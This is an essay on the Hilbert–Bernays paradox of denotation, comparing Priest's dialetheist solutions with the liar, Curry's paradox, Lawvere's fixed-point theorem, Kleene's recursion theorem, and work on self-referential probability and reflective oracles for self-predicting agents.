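Priest's solution in chapter 8 of *Towards Non-Being* is that t denotes more than one thing. He says that the natural semantics for such terms makes the substitutivity of identicals fail, so that line 6 no longer follows from line 5.

A natural rule is that a simple statement is true if it holds for at least one choice of denotations for its terms, and false if it fails for at least one choice. Suppose "the author of *Principia Mathematica*" denotes both Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. Then "Russell is the author of *Principia Mathematica*" is true, and so is "the author of *Principia Mathematica* is Whitehead". But it does not follow that Russell is Whitehead. Under this rule, an identity statement is true if its two terms share at least one denotation, so *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* can both be true when *a* = *c* is not.

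The function ζ suits this approach very well because it swaps 0 and 1. Let t and e each denote both numbers. Then ζ(e) denotes ζ(0) and ζ(1), which are 1 and 0, so t and ζ(e) denote exactly the same things, as they should. The whole derivation comes out true:

- t denotes 0 and t denotes 1, so lines 2 and 3 are true.
- t and e have denotations in common, so lines 4 and 5 are true.
- ζ(t) also denotes 0 and 1, so line 6, t = ζ(t), is true.

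The rule behind line 6 is invalid, but its conclusion is harmless in this case. Deriving a contradiction about ordinary numbers would take one more use of the rule, to infer 0 = 1 from 0 = t and t = 1. Both premises are true, and the conclusion is only false. But some sentences about t are both true and false. For example, "t = 0" is true because t denotes 0, and false because t denotes 1. The solution is dialetheist because it accepts such contradictions.

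On this rule, the substitutivity of identicals fails only for terms with several denotations. If a denotes just one thing and a = b is true, then b denotes that thing too, and anything true of a is also true of b. Ordinary arithmetic is therefore unaffected.

The "plus one" case is harder. If e denotes exactly what t denotes, then the set of t's denotations must stay the same when we add 1 to every member. No non-empty set of natural numbers does, because adding 1 removes its least member. For example, {0, 1, 2, …} becomes {1, 2, 3, …}. With ζ we could use a set whose members change places, but repeatedly adding 1 to a number never leads back to it.

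Letting e denote only some of the numbers that t denotes does not help. Let m be the least number that e denotes. Then t also denotes m. But t is e + 1, so m must be k + 1 for some smaller number k that e denotes, which contradicts the choice of m.

The rule for identities still allows one solution. Let e denote 0 and 1, and let t denote 1 and 2. Then t and e + 1 have the same denotations. Line 4 is true because e and t both denote 1, and line 5 is true for the same reason. Line 6, t = t + 1, is also true, because t + 1 denotes 2 and 3, and t also denotes 2. We cannot cancel t to get 0 = 1, because the cancellation law holds for single numbers and t denotes two.

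The drawback is that e, which means "a thing that 't' denotes", denotes 0, although t does not denote 0. The solution technically satisfies the Description Principle, because "t denotes e" is true for one choice of denotation, but one would expect e to denote something that t denotes.

Another option is to enlarge the domain. If it includes the negative whole numbers, t can denote all the whole numbers, since adding 1 to each of them leaves the set unchanged. But the same problem arises for a different function, f, if the language has a symbol for it. We can divide any infinite domain into endless rows, each with a first member, and let f move every object one place along its row. On each row, f then behaves just as "plus one" does on the natural numbers.

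So the proposal's success with ζ does not settle whether it works in general. Priest (2020), in *Metatheory and dialetheism*, says that one can prove that a theory with the denotation schema and descriptions is non-trivial (that is, does not prove everything), at least if "if and only if" in the schema means that each side is deducible from the other. He adds that matters are "less than straightforward", because they depend on what one assumes about denotation.

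Multiple denotation also resembles ambiguity, which Priest rejects as a solution. Bolander reports his argument that appeals to ambiguity or context still allow strengthened paradoxes. One can try to strengthen this paradox too, with the phrase "one more than the largest number that this phrase denotes". If the phrase denotes 3 and 7, it ought to denote 8 instead, and the same problem arises for any other finite collection of numbers. If it denotes infinitely many numbers, there is no largest one to add 1 to. A dialetheist could say that the phrase both denotes and does not denote certain numbers, but that response relies on a contradiction about "denotes", because having several denotations is not enough.

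### A schema without detachment

In *What If?*, Priest explores a solution that does not require a term to have more than one denotation, though he says his aim is "not to advocate it". He takes the "if and only if" in the denotation schema to be the material biconditional of LP, a logic in which a sentence can be true, false or both. On this reading, "if A then B" means "not-A or B".

Detachment, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B, fails in LP. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is only false. Since A is false, "not-A" is true, and so is "if A then B". A is also true, but B is not.

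The derivation uses detachment in lines 2 and 5, and Priest says that both steps fail. He then constructs a model to show that the theory is non-trivial. Its domain is the natural numbers with ordinary arithmetic, "x denotes y" is both true and false for every x and y, and a choice function interprets the epsilon terms. Every instance of the schema is true in this model because a material biconditional is true whenever one of its sides is both true and false.

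To see what happens to t in this model, let f be "plus one". Everything satisfies "t denotes y", so the choice function can pick any number for e. Suppose it picks 0. Then t = e + 1 = 1, and the lines come out as follows:

| Line | Content in this model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 = 1 | true |
| 2 | t denotes 1 | both |
| 3 | t denotes something | both |
| 4 | t denotes 0 | both |
| 5 | 1 = 0 | false |

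Line 2 is true here, even though the rule used to derive it is invalid. The derivation fails at line 5, where detachment would infer a sentence that is only false from one that is both true and false. Arithmetic is unaffected, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and the theory does not prove everything. "Plus one" causes no more difficulty than ζ.

This model would be an odd description of English, since in it "the least prime" both denotes and does not denote 17. Priest makes a similar comment about the corresponding model for truth, in which every sentence is both true and not true. The model is only needed to show that 0 = 1 does not follow. For t alone, a much smaller contradiction is enough, in which t denotes 1, both denotes and does not denote 0, and denotes nothing else. If the choice function picks 0 from these two numbers, t is again 0 + 1.

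The main problem with this solution is that we often need detachment to use the word "denotes". Suppose Ann writes down a phrase that denotes the winning number, and the phrase is "3²". We would conclude that the winning number is 9. But the step from "'3²' denotes the winning number" to "3² is the winning number" uses the schema and detachment. Priest raises the same problem for truth: if everything written in the Bible is true, and "there is a time for every purpose" is written there, we want to conclude that there is a time for every purpose.

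One remedy is to treat detachment as a default. In a variant of LP that Priest calls LPm, we may infer B from A and "if A then B" unless A is both true and false. This allows the inference about Ann's phrase, provided that nothing about "3²" is contradictory. It does not allow line 5, because "t denotes e" is contradictory.

Another remedy restores the inferences without exception. For truth, one can add rules that lead from A to "A is true" and back. The corresponding rules for denotation, from t = c to D(⟨t⟩, c) and back, bring back the paradox. By the first rule, t = t gives D(⟨t⟩, t), which is line 2. Lines 3 and 4 follow as before. By the reverse rule, D(⟨t⟩, e) gives t = e, which is line 5, and substitution gives t = f(t).

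The rule from t = c to D(⟨t⟩, c) is harmless without its converse, since in Priest's model every statement of the form D(⟨t⟩, c) is true. But the inference about Ann's phrase needs the converse. Priest concludes that once we add the rules, we seem to need a different kind of solution, such as multiple denotation.

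## Comparison with the liar, with programs and with agents that reason about themselves

Philosophers devised most of these solutions for the liar paradox and then adapted them to denotation. The liar sentence L is "L is not true". By the truth schema, "A" is true if and only if A, for every sentence A. So L is true if and only if L is not true. Each part of this argument has a counterpart in the Hilbert–Bernays argument:

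| | Liar | Hilbert–Bernays |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | the sentence L | the term t |
| Schema | True(⟨A⟩) if and only if A | d(⟨a⟩) = a |
| Possible values | true and false | the natural numbers |
| Operation | negation | adding 1 |
| Result | L if and only if not-L | t = t + 1 |

Logicians use both arguments to prove limits on formal theories. According to Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic has no formula True(x) for which it proves every instance of the truth schema. Higuchi (2025) gives a short proof in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. If there were such a formula, diagonalisation would supply a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to not-True(⟨L⟩). By the schema, the theory would also prove L equivalent to True(⟨L⟩), so it would be inconsistent.

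Unlike the liar, the sentence "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, and the truth schema allows it to be either true or false. Similarly, the denotation schema allows a term k that reads "the denotation of 'k'" to have any value.

### A shared diagonal argument

F. William Lawvere published a theorem in 1969 that covers both paradoxes. Lawvere used category theory, but Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem for ordinary sets and functions. Suppose a table has one row and one column for each member of a set A, and a member of a set B in every cell. Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x, so that each row is a function from A to B. The theorem is that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point.

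1. Let h(x) = g(E(x, x)). In other words, go down the diagonal of the table and apply g to each entry.
2. Since h is a function from A to B, it appears as some row a. So E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Put a for x: E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)). So E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Higuchi points out that no table of ordinary sets can contain every function if B has more than one member, because some function from B to B then has no fixed point. The theorem is therefore mostly useful for showing that the row h is missing when g has no fixed point. The proof needs only this row, and each paradox arises because the language seems to supply it.

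To get the Hilbert–Bernays argument, let A contain the codes of all terms with one free variable. Let E(a, x) be the number that the term with code a denotes when the numeral for x replaces its variable, and let g add 1. If the language has a denotation function d, the term d(δ(x)) + 1 expresses h, so h is the row for that term. The diagonal entry in this row is the value of t, and step 3 becomes t = t + 1. For the liar, A contains the codes of formulas with one free variable, the entries are truth values, and g is negation.

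Tarski's hierarchy removes the row h from the table. Saying that t denotes nothing instead adds an entry, "undefined", which stays the same when we add 1. But the larger set of entries allows new functions without fixed points. In Yanofsky's example with three values, g turns "true" into "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" into "true". The term u, "the denotation of 'u', plus one, or 0 if 'u' denotes nothing", uses a similar function, which adds 1 to every number and turns "undefined" into 0.

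Yanofsky concludes that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations." This is convincing for formal theories, where we can accept that a row is missing. But he admits that Richard's paradox remains, since an English phrase describes the number that is supposed to be missing from the list. The same is true of t.

### Where the two arguments differ

Deriving a contradiction from "L if and only if not-L" takes a further step. We can use excluded middle and show that L and not-L each lead to the other, or we can suppose L, derive a contradiction and conclude not-L. Field rejects both steps. The Hilbert–Bernays argument reaches t = t + 1 without either, and uses negation only when we add that 0 is not 1.

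Priest notes that deriving the liar paradox does not require excluded middle as a separate premise if the truth schema uses the material "if and only if". "If L is true, then L" means "L is not true, or L". Since L is the sentence "L is not true", both halves are L, so L follows. The converse gives "L is true" in the same way. Someone who rejects excluded middle can reply that this reading already presupposes it, because it turns "if A then A" into "not-A or A".

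Curry's paradox is about a sentence and, like the Hilbert–Bernays argument, does not need negation. Let C be "If C is true, then F", where F is any statement, such as "Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then if C is true, F holds. Since we supposed that C is true, F follows. This proves that if C is true, then F, which is C itself. So C is true, and so is F. Priest observes that most solutions that keep the truth schema forbid using the supposition "C is true" twice in this proof. This restriction does not block the derivation of t = t + 1, which makes no suppositions.

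Priest also says that paradoxes of denotation essentially require descriptive terms. The ordinary language of arithmetic illustrates this. Its closed terms contain only 0, successor, addition and multiplication, so a simple calculation gives the value of each. A formula can express this calculation, so the language can define denotation for all its own terms, although it cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

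We can go further and try to remove descriptions altogether. In 1905, Bertrand Russell proposed to paraphrase "the F is G" as "exactly one thing is F, and it is G". A formula defines a number if that number alone satisfies it. We replace t with a formula A(x) that means "A defines a number, and x is one more than it". If A defines n, then only n + 1 satisfies A, so n = n + 1, which is impossible. So A does not define a number. It follows that nothing satisfies A, which is consistent with A not defining a number, so there is no contradiction.

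The same paraphrase of u is still paradoxical. Let B(x) be "x is one more than the number B defines, or x is 0 and B defines no number". A contradiction follows whether or not B defines a number, but as with the liar, we need excluded middle or the step from "this leads to a contradiction" to "not this" to derive it. So the Hilbert–Bernays argument avoids these principles only because it treats descriptions as genuine terms, to which the law t = t applies.

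### Does one kind of paradox need one kind of solution?

These differences matter for Priest's Principle of Uniform Solution: "Same Kind of Paradox, Same Kind of Solution". Priest decides whether paradoxes are of the same kind with what he calls the Inclosure Schema, which develops an idea of Russell's. It concerns a collection Ω and a function c that applies to certain subcollections x of Ω, including Ω itself. There are two conditions:

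- *Transcendence*: c(x) is not in x.
- *Closure*: c(x) is in Ω.

When x is Ω, c(Ω) is both in Ω and not in it. For the liar, Ω is the collection of true sentences and, for any x that has a name, c(x) is the sentence "this sentence is not in x".

The Hilbert–Bernays paradox can also fit the inclosure schema. Let Ω contain every pair of a term and the number it denotes. For any subcollection x of Ω that has a name, form the term "the number that x pairs with this term, plus one", where "the number" is 0 if there is none. Let c(x) be the pair of this term and its value. If x pairs the term with k, the term's value is k + 1, so c(x) is not in x. If x pairs the term with nothing, c(x) is not in x either. By the denotation schema, c(x) is in Ω. When x is Ω, the term is the paradoxical term t.

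However, the proof of Transcendence now needs excluded middle to divide into cases, which the original argument did not use. Priest himself objects to attempts to fit Curry's paradox into the schema by adding a premise that its argument does not need, because the schema is meant to explain how a paradox arises. One could make the same objection here.

If the two paradoxes are of the same kind, the principle counts against some of their solutions. Field neither asserts nor denies L, but he asserts that t has no denotation. Priest accepts that L is both true and not true, but he cannot accept 0 = 1, so he needs an extra device for t, such as multiple denotation. By contrast, a schema without detachment treats the two paradoxes alike, as do Tarski's hierarchy and Simmons's theory of contexts.

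The principle is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) lists several philosophers who doubt that the Inclosure Schema correctly picks out the paradoxes of self-reference. Lawvere's theorem gives another reason for caution because, along with paradoxes, it covers Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members, which mathematicians accept as proved. So a shared diagonal structure is not enough to show that two arguments need the same treatment.

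### When is a term self-referential?

Anyone who wants to exempt self-referential expressions from the schemas has to define self-reference. In 2002, Leitgeb examined two definitions of self-reference for sentences and found problems with both.

Under one definition, a sentence refers to whatever its terms denote, and "all As are Bs" refers to every A. L therefore refers to itself, because it contains a name for L. But logically equivalent sentences can then differ in what they refer to. Let b be the sentence "either snow is white or it is not, or b is not true". It refers to itself, but it is equivalent to "either snow is white or it is not", which does not. Leitgeb finds this strange, since reference is supposed to be a matter of meaning.

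The other definition, which uses fixed points, would make every sentence self-referential. Under it, a sentence is self-referential if it is equivalent to the result of applying some operation to itself, and every sentence A is equivalent to "'A' is identical to 'A', and A". Leitgeb leaves open what a good definition would be.

The definition based on terms works better for terms. It counts t as self-referential because t contains δ(⟨s⟩), which denotes t's own code. Leitgeb's objection is also weaker here, because although "the number of words in this phrase" and "7" denote the same number, nobody would expect "7" to be self-referential.

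The fixed-point definition of self-reference is too broad for terms, as it is for sentences. The denotation schema gives 7 = d(⟨7⟩), which makes "7" a fixed point of the denotation function, although "7" has nothing to do with denotation. Picollo, in *Reference in Arithmetic*, gives a similar example for sentences. Arithmetic proves that 0 = 0 is equivalent to the statement that 0 = 0 is provable, but 0 = 0 is not about provability. She adds that the proofs of Gödel's theorem and similar results need only equivalences of this sort, and no deeper notion of self-reference. The Hilbert–Bernays argument likewise needs only the equation t = d(⟨t⟩) + 1. A ban on self-referential terms would need a definition of self-reference, but Uzquiano's infinite queue would escape a ban based on what a phrase's terms denote.

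### A program that runs itself and adds one

Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that for every computable function f that always gives an answer, there is a program e that behaves exactly like program f(e). Higuchi's proof is another diagonal argument:

1. For each x, let q(x) be the number of the following program: "Run program x on input x. If it halts with output v, run program v on the input you were given."
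2. Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x.
3. Let e = q(b). Program e first runs b on b, which gives f(q(b)) = f(e). It then runs program f(e), so it behaves exactly like f(e).

Let f(e) be the program "run program e on input 0 and add 1 to the result". By Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves the same way as f(e), so on input 0 it runs itself and adds 1. If it halted with output n, then n would equal n + 1, so it never halts. It starts a copy of itself, which starts another, and so on, so no copy ever gets a number to add 1 to. On a real computer, the program would run out of memory.

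Nothing is wrong with the self-reference here, and Kleene's theorem also gives a program that prints its own number. The theorem doesn't contradict the fact that no number equals its successor, because it is about what programs do, not their numbers. For example, Higuchi notes that some program e must compute the same function as program e + 1.

Computer scientists often represent a computation that never halts by an extra value ⊥ ("undefined"), with ⊥ + 1 = ⊥. They can then interpret a recursive definition by starting with ⊥ and applying the definition repeatedly. For the factorial function, where 0! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n!, each round gives the value for one more number. For the program that runs itself and adds 1, every round gives ⊥ + 1, which is ⊥. Assigning ⊥ to this program closely resembles the view that t denotes nothing.

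The program is a good model of t but gives little help with u. The program corresponding to u would run itself and add 1 if it halts, and would output 0 if it does not. If some program H could always tell whether a given program halts on input 0, we could use H and Kleene's theorem to write this program. If H returned "halts", the program would run itself and add 1, and so it would not halt. If H returned "does not halt", the program would output 0 and halt. So H cannot exist, which is a version of Alan Turing's halting theorem. Programs avoid the contradiction because they cannot in general detect that a computation never halts, but English speakers can easily say "or 0 if it denotes nothing", so this does not explain how to avoid the contradiction for u.

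### Agents that predict themselves

Suppose an agent must output one more than the output it predicts for itself. If it makes the prediction by running its own program, it never produces an output. If another device supplies a prediction p, the agent outputs p + 1, and the prediction is wrong by 1. The term t has the same structure, with a denotation in place of the prediction, so every candidate for the denotation function is wrong about t by 1.

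Diagonal arguments also arise for agents who reason about each other. In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper use Lawvere's theorem to analyse a paradox in which one agent has beliefs about what another assumes. This paradox is closer to the liar than to the Hilbert–Bernays paradox, since it concerns whether an assumption is wrong rather than the value of a number.

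Probabilities can help with paradoxes like the liar. If a sentence has probability x, its negation has probability 1 − x. The function that takes x to 1 − x has no fixed point if x must be 0 or 1, but it has the fixed point 1/2 if x can be any number from 0 to 1. Leitgeb uses this in *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008), where he requires that a sentence A and the sentence "'A' is true" always have the same probability. The liar sentence then has probability 1/2. He shows that this requirement is consistent, provided that probabilities need to add up only for finitely many separate cases at a time.

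Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a related approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They consider a language that can describe its own probability function P. If P(A) lies strictly between two fractions, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that P(A) lies strictly between them. P therefore assigns probability 1 to arbitrarily precise bounds on its own values, but not necessarily to statements of their exact values.

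The sentence G, "P(G) is less than 1/2", shows how this avoids a contradiction. If P(G) were less than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2. If P also assigned probability 1 to P(G) being exactly 1/2, P(G) would again be 0. But P only assigns probability 1 to P(G) being very close to 1/2, so P(G) can still be 1/2.

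The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem still holds for truth itself, and the loophole requires P, which assigns probabilities to sentences, to give probability 1 to a false sentence. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, P would assign H probability 1, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, and H is false.

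Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Kripke's theory of truth to probability. On her approach, an agent should be certain of a statement about its own probabilities if that statement is true. The word "true" matters here because paradoxical statements need not be true or false in a theory like Kripke's.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, applies similar ideas to programs that make random choices. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The paper's oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if M consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

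Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and if x were more than 1/2, it would have to answer no every time. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use such oracles to model agents who reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

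This method does not work for "plus one", since no real number x equals x + 1. Suppose we predict a probability for each possible output, and the agent picks a number at random with those probabilities and adds 1. For the prediction to be correct, the outputs must have the same probabilities as the numbers picked. The output is never 0, so 0 must have probability 0. The output is 1 only if the agent picks 0, so 1 must also have probability 0. The same reasoning gives every number probability 0, but the probabilities have to add up to 1.

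If the zero function ζ replaces "plus one", giving 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each is a correct prediction, because ζ swaps them. Multiple denotation likewise suited ζ better than "plus one". If we allow probabilities that are additive only over finitely many cases, as Leitgeb does, "plus one" also has a solution. But it gives every number probability 0, so it is useless as a prediction.
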